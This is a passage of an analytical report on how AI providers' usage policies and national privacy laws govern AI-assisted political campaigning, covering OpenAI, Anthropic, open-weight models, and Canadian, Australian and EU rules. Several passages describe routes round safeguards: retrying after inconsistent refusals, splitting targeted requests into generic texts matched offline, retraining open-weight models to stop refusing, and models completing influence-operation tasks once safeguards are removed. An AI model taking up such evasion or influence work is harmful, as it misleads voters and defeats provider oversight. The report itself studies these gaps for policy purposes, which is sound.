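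OpenAI replied that it was investigating the tools Reuters had identified and that an initial review had found "no evidence" that its technology was being used in the election. Reuters did not report any suspensions. OpenAI's finding is hard to reconcile with the developers' own statements, unless they were exaggerating. OpenAI may also not have seen Pemilu.AI's requests, if the app accessed GPT through Microsoft. The app ran on Microsoft's cloud service, and Rizal said it had worked closely with Microsoft to comply with the rules.

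The Council on Foreign Relations thought OpenAI probably had an inaccurate picture of how people around the world used its models. Semafor had raised a related concern in 2023 about how well the company could enforce its rules in languages other than English. Pemilu.AI fits both concerns, but without the results of OpenAI's investigation, it is impossible to tell which problem mattered more, if either did.

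OpenAI has been more active against covert operations. It banned accounts in the Philippines that mass-produced pro-government comments for Facebook and TikTok, as reported in *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*. The operation posted several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments under one news outlet's Facebook post. Most of the comments OpenAI found got no replies, likes or shares. The company has published regular reports on such operations since February 2024. Investigators can look for the pattern left by fake accounts posting similar comments, but a campaign drafting its own texts may look like any other marketing customer.

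### What ChatGPT would write

OpenAI can also enforce its rules by having ChatGPT refuse a request. In an August 2023 test, *Washington Post* reporters asked ChatGPT to write a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump, and to make a case for Biden to a city dweller in their 20s. It did both immediately. The message to the women promised economic growth, jobs and safety for their families, and the message to the young voter listed policies that would benefit young city residents.

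These messages were aimed at demographic groups, a use OpenAI had banned five months earlier. Malfacini told the Post that the company didn't want to "wade into those waters" of politics, but also didn't want to accidentally block useful material, such as a disease-prevention campaign or a small business's marketing. Engadget reports that she conceded the nuances of the rules would make enforcement difficult.

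The Mozilla Foundation ran a similar test on January 15, 2024, the day OpenAI published its election statement. Its researcher, Jesse McCrosky, used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to generate personalized campaign ads for several invented voters in about five minutes, without any special tricks. McCrosky concluded that OpenAI had apparently not trained or instructed ChatGPT to refuse such requests. OpenAI could still have flagged the account afterward, though the Mozilla Foundation had received no response when it published the results.

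Some of the tools were in OpenAI's own GPT Store, a marketplace where users share customized versions of ChatGPT. The Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM found several there with an Indian election theme. One, called Election Pundit, wrote a video script for an ad campaign highlighting the strengths of the ruling party, the BJP.

The Washington Post's September 2026 analysis found that ChatGPT sometimes answered and sometimes refused the same prompt. Inconsistent refusals do little to stop users, because they can ask again. If ChatGPT refused half the time and each attempt were independent, a staff member who tried up to three times would get the text seven times out of eight.

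Refusing individual requests is also a poor way to enforce a rule about scale. A student, a reporter and a campaign could all ask ChatGPT for the same single message to suburban women, and only the campaign might send it to 20,000 people. The 2023 and 2024 tests exposed clear failures because OpenAI's rules then covered targeted material regardless of scale. Under the 2026 rule, writing one sample message without distributing it may not be a violation.

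Monitoring accounts would work better. OpenAI told Semafor in 2023 that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text that appeared related to elections or lobbying. Such a system could flag an account that produced 2,000 versions of a text about rent. It would probably miss a staff member who wrote one text a day and pasted it into another company's software. Shortly before the midterms, OpenAI also set up an effort to prevent rogue behavior by its models and violations of its terms, according to *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026).

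### Campaigns that paid OpenAI

A 2026 Washington Post analysis found that 39 congressional candidates reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions, and two of them listed advertising as the purpose. Paying for ChatGPT doesn't break OpenAI's rules, which permit many campaign uses, and even the advertising payments don't prove a violation. A campaign that listed its subscription under advertising could have used it to brainstorm slogans, which OpenAI allows, or to generate hundreds of versions of an ad, which it prohibits.

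The figure of 39 almost certainly understates how many campaigns used ChatGPT. Staff can use free or personal accounts, and many campaigns hire consultants who pay for their own accounts. A candidate's spending reports would show the consultant's fee but not the software the consultant used.

### Why draw the line there

OpenAI's stated reason for the ban has changed. In January 2024, it wanted to know how effective its tools were at personalized persuasion, which researchers could measure. Researchers have since found that a conversation with a chatbot can change people's opinions considerably, but that using personal data adds little. Those results support the ban on campaign chatbots more than the ban on individualized messages.

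By 2026 OpenAI was justifying its limits on campaign uses as a way to give "the public, civil society, and governments more time to adapt to AI". Tech Policy Press presumes that the ban also reflects concerns about microtargeting. OpenAI's newer reason doesn't depend on whether tailoring messages works, and the company has set no date or test for deciding that society has adapted.

A delay also helps only if campaigns can't easily get the same service elsewhere. Kennedy's campaign could get it elsewhere. A campaign can also train an open-weight model to persuade, as the researchers in the British chatbot experiments did. The time gained by OpenAI's rule therefore depends partly on other providers' rules.

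Political consultants understandably object that the line is arbitrary. The rules let a campaign use ChatGPT to write a phone script that volunteers read to 20,000 voters, but not to write 20,000 individualized texts, even if those texts are no more persuasive.

The best defense of the distinction is that relying on people limits how much a campaign can do. At 12 conversations an hour, volunteers would need almost 1,700 hours to read the script to all 20,000 voters, and any of them could refuse to read something they thought was false. Software could send the texts in minutes. This also explains why OpenAI doesn't accept human review of individualized messages as a substitute for human delivery, since a tired employee can approve hundreds of texts an hour while barely looking at them.

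The defense is much weaker for a single fundraising email to the whole list. The campaign could already email all 50,000 people at once, and ChatGPT would save perhaps half an hour of writing.

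## Anthropic's changing rule on voter targeting, and the rules of other providers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have a stricter rule on campaigning than OpenAI has now, but it has since loosened that rule twice. Since November 12, 2026, its usage policy has not specifically banned using personal data to target voters, though it still prohibits deceiving them. A campaign that may not use ChatGPT to write a different text for each voter may therefore be able to use Claude. The campaign can also avoid both companies' rules by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

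### From a ban on campaigning to a ban on deception

In June 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned all campaigning, including promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", asking for votes or donations, and lobbying. Read literally, the policy barred a parent from using Claude to ask the town council for longer library hours.

Anthropic enforced the ban. Its *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, including warnings and, for some repeat violators, account bans. Most of the violations Anthropic found around the US election involved political campaigning. The company named no customers, so the violators could have been professional campaigns or people writing posts for a favorite candidate.

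The next version took effect on September 15, 2025. Users had told the company that the blanket ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025). Anthropic now allowed political writing but prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", as quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). A campaign could ask Claude to write a fundraising email to its whole list, but not a separate email to each supporter based on that person's history.

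Anthropic said at the time that it wanted to prevent activity that was "misleading or invasive". Invasiveness is a reason to restrict targeting even when every message is true, since someone can reasonably dislike a campaign's use of their data whether or not it makes the messages more persuasive. This objection therefore doesn't depend on the findings of persuasion research.

Anthropic dropped the targeting ban in the third version, published on October 8, 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) gives the effective date as November 12, nine days after the midterms, so the ban applied throughout the campaign, when many consultants in both parties were using Claude. The change was easy to miss. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, captured the new text on October 21, but its automated summary of the changes covers weapons, security research and enforcement without mentioning voters.

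Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents the change as "refocusing" the elections section and describes most of the new policy as clarification. According to *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), the section now concentrates on deceiving voters and disrupting elections. Anthropic also moved its rules on fake accounts and hidden senders into a new section that covers both commercial and political deception. The company had found state media outlets, propaganda offices and companies using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites.

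Those cases are a good reason for stricter rules on deception, but they have little to do with a campaign that signs its own messages. For such a campaign, the new version removes the main restriction on using Claude with a voter file.

### What a campaign can now do with Claude

The House campaign from the earlier example wants 2,000 versions of a text about rent, each for a different voter. OpenAI bans this even if staff check every message. Anthropic no longer has a clause against it and doesn't require anyone to check the messages. Its *Usage Policy* requires review by a qualified person when Claude makes recommendations in 11 areas, such as credit, housing and employment, but politics isn't one of them. The campaign could apparently also ask Claude which voters should get the text.

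Other clauses still limit how the campaign obtains and uses the data. The campaign may not break privacy law, and it may not collect private information, such as health data or non-public contact details, without permission. Anthropic does not explain whether a campaign has permission if it buys a voter's cell phone number from a data company and the voter never agreed to the sale.

The clause on profiles covers combining personal data from several sources to build profiles of people, without their awareness and agreement, for sale or disclosure to others. That closely describes what a voter data company does, but the clause applies only if the profiles further some other use that Anthropic prohibits, and persuading voters honestly is no longer such a use. The clause also doesn't cover a campaign that builds profiles only for itself, because the campaign isn't selling or disclosing them.

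Scoring voters is less clearly allowed. Anthropic prohibits rating people on their "trustworthiness or social behavior" unless they have been notified or have consented. The clause seems aimed at social credit schemes and probably doesn't cover support scores, which estimate whom a person prefers. Turnout scores are harder to classify because they depend mostly on whether a person has voted before, which is arguably social behavior.

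A campaign could also break Anthropic's surveillance rules unintentionally. The rules prohibit tracking people without their consent by monitoring their online activities, communications or associations, and they also cover the analysis of data collected earlier. A campaign can presumably ask Claude to summarize canvassers' notes, but asking it to search a named voter's old social media posts for signs of party loyalty might break the rules. Anthropic also bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A campaign could therefore break the policy by having Claude label each voter "angry" or "anxious", though it may sort voters' replies by topic.

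The rule on manipulation covers products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to impair people's decisions. A text that invents an eviction deadline does this, but one that tells a renter about a candidate's housing plan doesn't, even if software picked the renter. A true but frightening message is harder to judge when a campaign sends it only to people it believes are easily frightened. Using personal data this way could make the message manipulative, so some targeting may break the policy even without a clause that mentions targeting.

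Of Anthropic's rules, an honest campaign may be most likely to break the one against false or misleading information about candidates, parties and policies, which has no stated exception for mistakes. In the British chatbot experiments, researchers estimated that a chatbot using the most persuasive combination of methods would get 30% of its factual claims wrong. A Claude bot with that error rate would break the policy in almost every conversation, regardless of what it knew about the voter.

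### What voters have to be told

Anthropic allows its customers to run chatbots that talk with the public, but they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, at least at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface. The notice doesn't have to name Claude. A campaign that texts voters doesn't control the messaging app's interface, so it would have to put the notice in the conversation.

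The Wisconsin bot called itself a "virtual assistant", which may or may not be clear enough. Anthropic also doesn't define "session", so if a voter texts the same number in August and again in October, the campaign has to decide whether the October exchange counts as a new session.

The rule for one-way messages is looser. Anthropic prohibits automated calls and messages to voters at scale that "conceal their artificial origin". A campaign clearly breaks this rule if it signs AI-written texts with an invented volunteer's name, but it may not if it just doesn't mention AI, since leaving out a fact isn't always concealing it. The personalized letters in the Kentucky primary had no AI disclaimer, but it's also uncertain whether a printed letter counts as an automated message.

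Anthropic prohibits intentionally hiding the sponsor of content meant to influence public opinion, so an outside group may not use Claude to text voters while posing as a neighborhood association.

### Anthropic's election tests

*An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic uses 600 prompts to test whether Claude follows its election rules. Half are harmful requests that Claude should refuse, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half are legitimate requests that it should help with. The legitimate requests include some for campaign content, which would have violated the policy two years earlier. In the results published in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to every prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them.

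These scores provide little information about voter targeting, which Anthropic still banned in April. Neither its examples of harmful requests nor its summary of prohibited election uses in the same post included targeting. Targeting would also be hard to measure with isolated prompts, because a request for a message to a 34-year-old nurse about rent looks the same whether the writer wants one sample or is working through a list of 50,000 people.

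Claude did somewhat worse in longer exchanges. Anthropic simulated users who tried, step by step, to set up an influence operation with fake personas or fabricated content. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time. Anthropic adds monitoring and further instructions when it releases the models, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower, but a determined operator can start a new conversation after each refusal.

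Few users seem to break the election rules. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, about one in 50,000 contained a request that violated them. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) also calls misuse rare, although politics came up in about 10% of US conversations on Election Day.

But these usage figures describe Claude.ai, the company's consumer app. A texting company would normally connect its own software to the model instead. Counting conversations also hides differences in scale, because one conversation might produce a single leaflet and another a template for 100,000 texts.

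### How the rules compare

Google's Gemini was the second most widely used AI tool among consultants in both parties. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids dangerous activities and any violation of applicable law, so a campaign that uses Gemini to profile voters in breach of privacy law also breaks Google's rules. In countries where privacy law exempts political parties, this restriction prohibits much less, as does Anthropic's clause on privacy law.

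The table compares OpenAI's rule and the three versions of Anthropic's rule with the MIT license, under which the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model V3.2. The MIT license is a standard software license that lets people use the product for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. The last column covers only what the contract requires, and the law may require more.

| Rules | Campaign text | Individual targeting | Voter-facing chatbot | Disclosure of AI |
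|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Drafts allowed, scaled messaging banned | Banned | Banned | Doesn't arise, because campaign chatbots are banned |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Banned | Banned with all campaigning | Banned if it campaigns | Required for chatbots |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Allowed | Banned | Probably allowed without targeting | Required for chatbots |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Allowed | No specific ban | Allowed | Required for chatbots; automated messages at scale may not conceal AI |
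| DeepSeek V3.2, MIT license | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not required |

### When a campaign buys through a vendor

A campaign that wants to text voters with AI often hires a texting company, which pays a provider for access to a model. Anthropic's policy formally covers everyone in this chain, including the end users of products built on Claude. Cornelißen points out that it also binds people who get the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Customers are also responsible for what their AI agents do, so a vendor is responsible for a misleading text even if its agent sent it without being told to.

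In practice, the campaign has less to lose than the vendor. The campaign may not know which model it is using, since texting companies rarely advertise this. If Anthropic finds a violation, the obvious step is to suspend the vendor's account. The campaign would then lose a supplier but keep its own accounts. The vendor may also be able to connect its software to a different model, as the group behind Dean.Bot asked its vendor to do in 2024.

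A vendor with dozens of clients has a stronger reason to obey, because one careless campaign could interrupt service for all of them. The new policy adds to that pressure. Rijo notes that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act if it learned of a violation and now needs only to suspect one, though it has also added warnings as a milder response. A cautious vendor might therefore set stricter rules for its clients than Anthropic does.

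Enforcement depends on what the provider can observe. Anthropic uses automated classifiers and a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Google combines automated systems with human review, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Such systems could easily recognize 2,000 requests with identical instructions and a different voter's age, job and street in each.

However, the provider can't see what happens outside its servers. It doesn't know whether anyone sent the messages, who paid for them or whether the voters agreed to the use of their data. It may not see the AI disclosure either, because the vendor's software can add it to the first text without involving the model.

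This makes Anthropic's current rules harder to enforce than the targeting ban they replaced. Under the old ban, a prompt that combined one voter's profile with a request for a campaign message was strong evidence of a violation. Now the same prompt may be legitimate, and a violation can depend on whether the campaign is who it claims to be, whether its statements are true and what else appears in the text. Anthropic has narrowed its ban to the conduct that does the most obvious harm, but its own records contain less of the evidence it needs to identify violations.

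Even the old ban was easy to get around. A vendor could have asked Claude for 20 generic texts addressed to groups such as renters, veterans and parents, then used its own software to match the texts to people in the voter file. Anthropic would have seen 20 ordinary pieces of campaign writing and no personal data. In the earlier advertising experiments, tailoring to a single trait did as well as tailoring to several, so the vendor might have lost little by working this way.

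### Running a model without a provider

When a campaign downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer doesn't receive the prompts, so it can't monitor the conversations. The developer also has no account to suspend and can't recall the copy if it later changes its terms.

Several leading Chinese developers have attached few conditions to their models. DeepSeek uses the MIT license, and Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in 2025 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 license. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 the same year with one unusual condition, which would not affect any House campaign: products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.

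Meta's licenses for its Llama models are stricter. The policy attached to Llama 3.1 in 2024, for example, prohibited passing off the model's output as human-written. But when a campaign runs its own copy of the model, Meta doesn't see what it generates, so Meta would probably learn of a violation only from a voter, a reporter or a former employee. It could then threaten legal action, but the threat is unlikely to stop a text message from going out before election day.

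The user of an open-weight model can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. Anthropic tested whether its latest models would plan and run influence operations on their own. With their safeguards in place, the models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, though they would still have needed substantial human direction in practice. Anthropic's models are closed, but the developer of an open-weight model can't stop users from removing its safeguards.

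Staying independent of AI providers is harder with a large model. The Kentucky candidate's software ran mostly on a computer with a gaming graphics card, which can run a small model but not one the size of DeepSeek V3.2. A campaign that wants a model that large has to buy or rent far more powerful hardware. If it uses a hosting company to run the model instead, that company can set its own rules and may be able to monitor the traffic.

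The campaign may also get a less persuasive model. DeepSeek V3.2 had about a third less effect than Claude Sonnet 5 when both argued openly for or against a basic income. In the earlier example of 100,000 texts, that would mean 68 votes instead of 100. The campaign could try to recover some of the lost votes by training the model to persuade, as the British researchers did with a small Llama model.

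## Canada and Australia: parties exempt from privacy law

Privacy law covers political parties in the European Union and Britain but largely exempts them in Canada and Australia. Canada's federal parties have to follow few privacy rules beyond the policies they write themselves. Australia's registered parties are exempt from the national Privacy Act.

A British Columbia court ruled in 2024 that Canada's federal parties had to obey the province's privacy law. In March 2026, Parliament overrode the ruling with a law backdated by almost 26 years.

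### Three voters and four parties

The dispute began when three British Columbia residents asked the federal Conservatives, Greens, Liberals and New Democrats what information the parties held about them, how they used it and who else had received it. All four parties replied, but the residents complained to the provincial privacy commissioner. The parties objected that federal statutes, including the Canada Elections Act, already governed how they handled personal data.

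Loukidelis (2022), acting for the commissioner's office, rejected that objection in *Order P22-02* and held that British Columbia's Personal Information Protection Act applied to federal parties. There was no independent oversight of how parties used personal data at the time, and experts quoted in CTV News' *B.C. privacy law applies to federal political parties, commissioner's office finds* (2022) thought the decision could change that.

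The Liberals, Conservatives and New Democrats went to court together and argued, according to The Hill Times, that Parliament meant to be the only authority on federal elections. Canadian courts set aside a provincial law if it is impossible to obey both that law and a federal one, or if it would frustrate the federal law's purpose. They can also rule that provincial law does not apply to the core of a federal power.

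In *Liberal Party of Canada v. The Complainants* (2024), Justice Gary Weatherill of the Supreme Court of British Columbia considered all three grounds and sided with Loukidelis. The first ground was weak because a party can follow the elections act and still show a voter their own record. Weatherill also noted that Parliament's 2023 amendments to the act, which dealt with party privacy policies, set no minimum standards and provided no way to check whether parties followed their policies and no penalties if they didn't, according to Richmond News.

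The ruling meant that federal parties needed consent to collect, use or disclose British Columbia voters' information, according to *Federal political parties collecting sensitive voter data in a regulatory void* (Schofield, 2024). All three parties appealed in June 2024. The appeal became much less important after Parliament passed a law giving them what they had sought in court.

### Bill C-4

The government put the change in Bill C-4, a June 2025 affordability bill that dealt mostly with income tax and carbon charges. Advocates warned that the change could encourage microtargeting with little oversight (Penrose, 2026, *Canada's political parties want to be exempt from provincial privacy laws*).

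The Senate tried to amend Bill C-4 to require the government to create real privacy obligations within three years. The government rejected the amendment, according to Ground News' *Senate’s amendment for Bill C-4 rejected, government vows to protect Canadians’ privacy*. The bill became law on March 12, 2026.

Part 4 of the Government of Canada's *Making Life More Affordable for Canadians Act* (2026) lets a federal party carry out "any activities in relation to personal information" to support its candidates, as long as it follows its own privacy policy and federal law. The party doesn't have to obey provincial privacy laws unless its policy provides otherwise. It also doesn't have to give people access to their information or correct mistakes. These exemptions also cover candidates, volunteers and anyone else acting on the party's behalf, which would include a hired data firm.

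Parliament made these exemptions retroactive to May 31, 2000, so they also cover the years in which the three residents made their requests. A party's duty to follow its own policy is not retroactive.

### Bill C-25

The government had promised further privacy protections to overcome the Senate's resistance, according to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA). It introduced them in Bill C-25, two weeks after C-4 became law. The bill, the Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), received royal assent on June 18, and the new privacy clauses took effect the same day.

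A federal party's privacy policy must now:

- require safeguards that match the sensitivity of the data;
- require the party to tell people about a breach that creates "a real risk of significant harm" to them;
- require the party to make sure that anyone it transfers data to protects it equally well;
- forbid the party to mislead people about why it collects their data, to sell the data or to publish it in order to cause harm.

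Party leaders had three months to submit their policies to the Chief Electoral Officer, who runs federal elections. A registered party that does not faces removal from the register. The Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces the elections act, can penalize a party that breaks its policy and can now summon witnesses and demand documents when investigating.

These powers address part of Weatherill's criticism, since the law now sets some minimum standards and provides for penalties. But the standards mostly concern data security. The CCLA objects that the law protects voters from outsiders who might steal the data without limiting what the parties do with it. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, makes a similar point in JURIST's *Canada rights groups calls for privacy legislation regulating federal political parties*, noting that the law doesn't limit the purposes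 for which parties collect data or how long they keep it.

The BC Freedom of Information and Privacy Association (FIPA), which campaigns for privacy rights, asked senators to go much further. Its *Submission to the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs* (2026) called for rights of access and correction, oversight by a privacy regulator, limits on sharing data as well as selling it, and a lower threshold for reporting breaches. Parliament adopted none of these. FIPA is right that the breach rule gives a party a lot of discretion, because the party has to judge how much harm its own mistake might do. The act's non-exhaustive list of harms includes identity theft, humiliation and job loss, but not political manipulation or intimidation at the polls.

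### What a Canadian voter can demand

| Demand | Must a federal party comply? |
|---|---|
| Show me what you hold about me | No, unless the party's own policy promises it |
| Correct a mistake | No, unless its policy promises it |
| Delete my record | No, unless its policy promises it |
| Stop profiling me | No, unless its policy promises it |
| Tell me what types of data you hold | Yes, in a published policy, but not person by person |
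| Tell me if someone steals my data | Yes, if there is a real risk of significant harm |
| Don't sell my data | Yes |

A voter can still ask for any of these things, but if the party refuses, the voter has no privacy regulator to appeal to. A complaint to the Commissioner of Canada Elections would have to show that the party broke its own policy, which is difficult for a voter who can't see their record.

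C-4 took away British Columbians' right to access their data and the requirement, under the 2024 ruling, that a party get consent to use it. Voters could have objected to profiling by withholding that consent. Voters in most of the country did not have this protection. OpenMedia, a digital rights group that supports stricter rules, noted at the time of the ruling in its *Backgrounder Liberal Party of Canada v. The Complainants* (2024) that Canadians generally had no legal right to see, correct or leave a party's database.

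### When the database goes into a language model

Suppose a federal party has records on 500,000 voters, including notes from canvassers. It uses a language model to predict each voter's main concern and party preference, then write each voter an email.

Canadian privacy rules allow nearly all of this. A party's privacy policy must list the types of information the party uses and give examples of how it uses them. The only examples the act suggests are whether the party works online or uses cookies, so a policy could probably comply without mentioning language models.

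The model's guesses are probably personal information too, because the act defines that as information about an identifiable individual. But parties are exempt from the act, so if the model labels a retired nurse as a young parent who opposes immigration, the nurse can't demand to see or correct the label. The nurse might learn of the mistake only if the party used it in an email, as happened with some of the AI-written letters in Kentucky.

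Under C-25, a party that runs the model on a provider's servers has to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the data gets equal protection there. A business account with strict limits on storage and training might meet that standard. A volunteer who pastes 200 records into a personal chatbot account would probably break the party's privacy policy. If the party runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it transfers no data, so this rule doesn't apply.

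The party also may not mislead people about why it is collecting their data. A canvasser would break that rule by presenting a party's questionnaire as neutral academic research, but probably not by asking about rent without mentioning that software will use the answer to write an email.

If the party wants to use ChatGPT for this, OpenAI's ban on individualized campaign messages is a greater obstacle than Canadian privacy law.

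Three provincial parties in British Columbia have promised more than federal law requires. They signed a voluntary code, announced by the office of the province's privacy commissioner (OIPC), in which they commit to disclosing models that predict information about individuals and to never presenting an AI as a human.

Canada's Chief Electoral Officer told members of Parliament on November 3, 2026 that AI can help senders reach targeted audiences, and that people increasingly struggle to tell who sent a message and why they received it. Elections Canada's *Remarks of the Chief Electoral Officer before the Standing Committee* (2026) explains that the law requires a line naming the source only on election advertising. The officer wants that requirement to cover electoral communications generally, which would presumably include a chatbot's texts.

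### The Alberta leak

In spring 2026 a separatist group in Alberta, the Centurion Project, published a database with private information on nearly three million people. According to The Canadian Press' *Alberta changes voter list rules, eyes new legislation after privacy breach* (2026), investigators traced it to a copy of the official voter list that the province's elections agency had given to a fringe party, the Republican Party of Alberta. The list contained names, home addresses, phone numbers and a unique identifier for each voter.

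The leak exposed data that could be used to build voter profiles, but not a party's guesses about what people believe. It was still serious, because a home address can endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner. Anyone with the list could also link it to other data, and the identifier would make it easier to keep track of each person.

The elections agency, Elections Alberta, got an emergency court order requiring the group to name everyone who had received or had access to the list. The group named almost 600 people. According to FIPA, the agency later said the true number could be in the thousands. A court can order people to return or delete a file, but nobody can be sure that every copy is gone.

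Alberta's privacy law doesn't apply to political parties, so the province's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, could investigate only the company behind the Centurion Project. She had no power to examine how the Republican Party had stored the list or why the company had it. Elections Alberta and the police opened their own investigations. Some residents have filed a proposed class action against the provincial government, Elections Alberta and the party. Farrell (2026) reported in *Lawsuit filed over voter privacy breach affecting almost three million Albertans* that the allegations are unproven and that a judge must approve the class action before it can proceed.

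In September the province temporarily stopped giving parties voters' names and addresses. Until the end of 2026, their copies of the voter list show only how many voters live in each area, so parties can't use them to contact anyone. On November 23 the government proposed a permanent change, which Farrell (2026) describes in *Alberta proposes new restrictions, penalties for provincial voter list after leak*. Only parties with a member in the legislature or candidates in more than half of Alberta's districts would get the list, and they would have to pay a $100,000 security deposit.

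These limits would have made this leak less likely, since a fringe party might not have qualified for the list. But they favor established parties, which hold far more information about voters than the official list contains. A large party could still leak its whole database, and the privacy commissioner would still have no power to investigate.

Bills C-4 and C-25 don't apply to a provincial party such as the Republicans. If a federal party had caused the same leak, C-25 would have required it to have safeguards and probably to warn the people affected. The ban on selling data would not have applied if the party had given the list away.

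### The arguments for exempting Canadian parties

The federal government's main argument is that federal elections need a single national rule. In a speech to senators, the Government of Canada (2025) said C-4 would clarify Parliament's intent that federal law alone should govern parties' use of personal information. There is a practical case for this, since different provincial rules would complicate a national campaign in which volunteers in Ontario may phone voters in British Columbia.

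This argument supports a federal privacy law, but it doesn't justify letting parties write their own policies. The Centre for Digital Rights, an advocacy group, proposed in 2019 that the federal privacy law for businesses also cover parties, its lawyer told the Senate of Canada. The Privacy and Access Council of Canada disputes that C-4 created the promised "uniform" and "complete" system. Each party still decides whether to let people see or correct their data, so a voter's rights now depend on the party instead of the province.

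The Centre for Digital Rights also argues that C-4 violates the constitutional division of powers and voters' right to cast an informed vote. If a court agreed, provincial law could apply again.

A second argument is that parties have to reach people who never asked to hear from them. If a party needed consent before it could record a name and address, it would mostly talk to its existing supporters, and a new party would have almost nobody to contact. This is a good reason not to require consent for every use of data. It doesn't justify letting a party refuse to show voters their records or correct mistakes, since the party could still contact those voters afterward. Access requests take staff time, and opponents could flood a party with them shortly before an election, but a law could allow a longer deadline during campaigns.

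Letting voters refuse profiling would hamper parties more. It would probably affect their efforts to turn out voters more than their efforts to persuade them, because personal data added little to chatbots' persuasiveness in the British experiments.

Most Canadians agree with the critics when asked. In an April 2026 Ipsos poll of 2,001 adults, 80% said parties should follow the same privacy rules as businesses and public bodies, and 84% wanted a right of access. 70% of respondents hadn't known that parties were treated differently. The poll was commissioned by FIPA and other groups that want stricter rules. It shows broad support for the idea, but it doesn't show that the issue will affect how many people vote.

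OpenMedia's *Our Data Isn't Political Currency* (2026) reports that the continuing campaign to bring parties under privacy law has gathered more than 18,400 signatures on a petition to Parliament. The federal government made no commitment in its reply, which said that "in a healthy democracy, there is always more work to do".

### Australia's exemption

Australia's exemption is older than Canada's and was never in doubt in the same way. When Parliament extended the Privacy Act to private organizations in 2000, it left out registered political parties. It also exempted members of parliament and local councillors when they handle data for elections, referendums or other political activity. Parties' contractors, subcontractors and volunteers are exempt for the same kinds of work.

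Because Australia's exemption also covers contractors, a party could hire a company to combine its voter records with purchased data and use a language model to infer each person's concerns and write the messages. The Privacy Act would generally not apply to that work, though the company would lose the exemption if it reused the data to sell insurance. In Canada, by contrast, a federal party must at least make sure that its contractor protects the data. Australian voters, like Canadian voters, have no right under privacy law to see or correct a party's record of them.

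Australia's government defended the exemption as a way to protect free political communication, which the country's High Court treats as an implied constitutional freedom. A privacy law could restrict that freedom by, for example, stopping a party from writing to voters about a policy, but a duty to store data securely or correct a wrong address wouldn't restrict it.

In *For Your Information* (2008), the Australian Law Reform Commission, the government's independent legal adviser, recommended ending the exemption for political parties. The Privacy Act would still not apply wherever it would infringe the constitutional freedom of political communication. Parliament didn't adopt this proposal, but it is better than a blanket exemption because it protects political speech without excusing careless storage of personal data.

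In a 2023 survey for the national privacy regulator, 82% of Australians wanted the law to cover political parties, almost the same share as in Canada. A government review that year proposed narrowing the parties' exemption and requiring them to publish a privacy policy, protect their data and let people opt out of targeted advertising. Parties could still target people by political opinion, but not by other sensitive traits such as health or religion. Australians would have gained the right to refuse at least some uses of their profiles, which Canadians lack.

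The government only "noted" those proposals in September 2023, but accepted most of the review's other recommendations fully or in principle. The first package of privacy reforms, which Parliament passed in late 2024, left the political exemption unchanged.

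## The European Union and Britain: parties under data protection law

Political parties in the European Union and Britain must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, or Britain's version of it. Voters there can therefore demand that a party give them a copy of its record about them, correct mistakes in it, and stop using it for direct marketing. Canadian and Australian parties may refuse such requests. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) adds stricter rules for political ads, and the EU's AI Act will impose duties on some campaign software from December 2027.

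These rules restrict much of what language models make easy, such as guessing people's opinions and writing to them individually. But the rules cover online ads more fully than letters or phone calls, and the authorities have been slow to act on violations.

### Political opinions under the GDPR

The GDPR lists political opinions among its "special categories" of personal data, along with health, religion and ethnic origin. An organization may not use such data unless an exception applies. Four exceptions matter most to parties:

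- The person has explicitly consented.
- The data concerns the party's members, former members or regular contacts, and the party doesn't pass it on without consent.
- The person has clearly made the information public.
- A national law allows the use for reasons of substantial public interest.

The GDPR's preamble adds that countries may let parties compile data on political opinions during elections if there are appropriate safeguards. In 2018, Spain passed a law that let parties collect people's political opinions from websites. Its Constitutional Court struck the provision down the next year because it lacked those safeguards.

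The rules on sensitive data still apply when a party guesses people's political opinions instead of asking for them. According to the preamble of Regulation 2024/900, putting people into a category by political belief counts as using sensitive data "regardless of whether that categorisation is true". A language model's label of "probably conservative" is therefore sensitive even when it is wrong, as it often is when the model has only one short text. The label remains sensitive if the party renames the category "segment C". A label like "worried about rent" is harder to classify, since supporters of any party can worry about rent.

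### The Commission's own campaign on X

The European Commission, the EU's executive, broke these rules in September 2023. It had proposed a law, which critics called "chat control", to make online services scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. To build support, it ran ads on the social network X from September 15 to 28.

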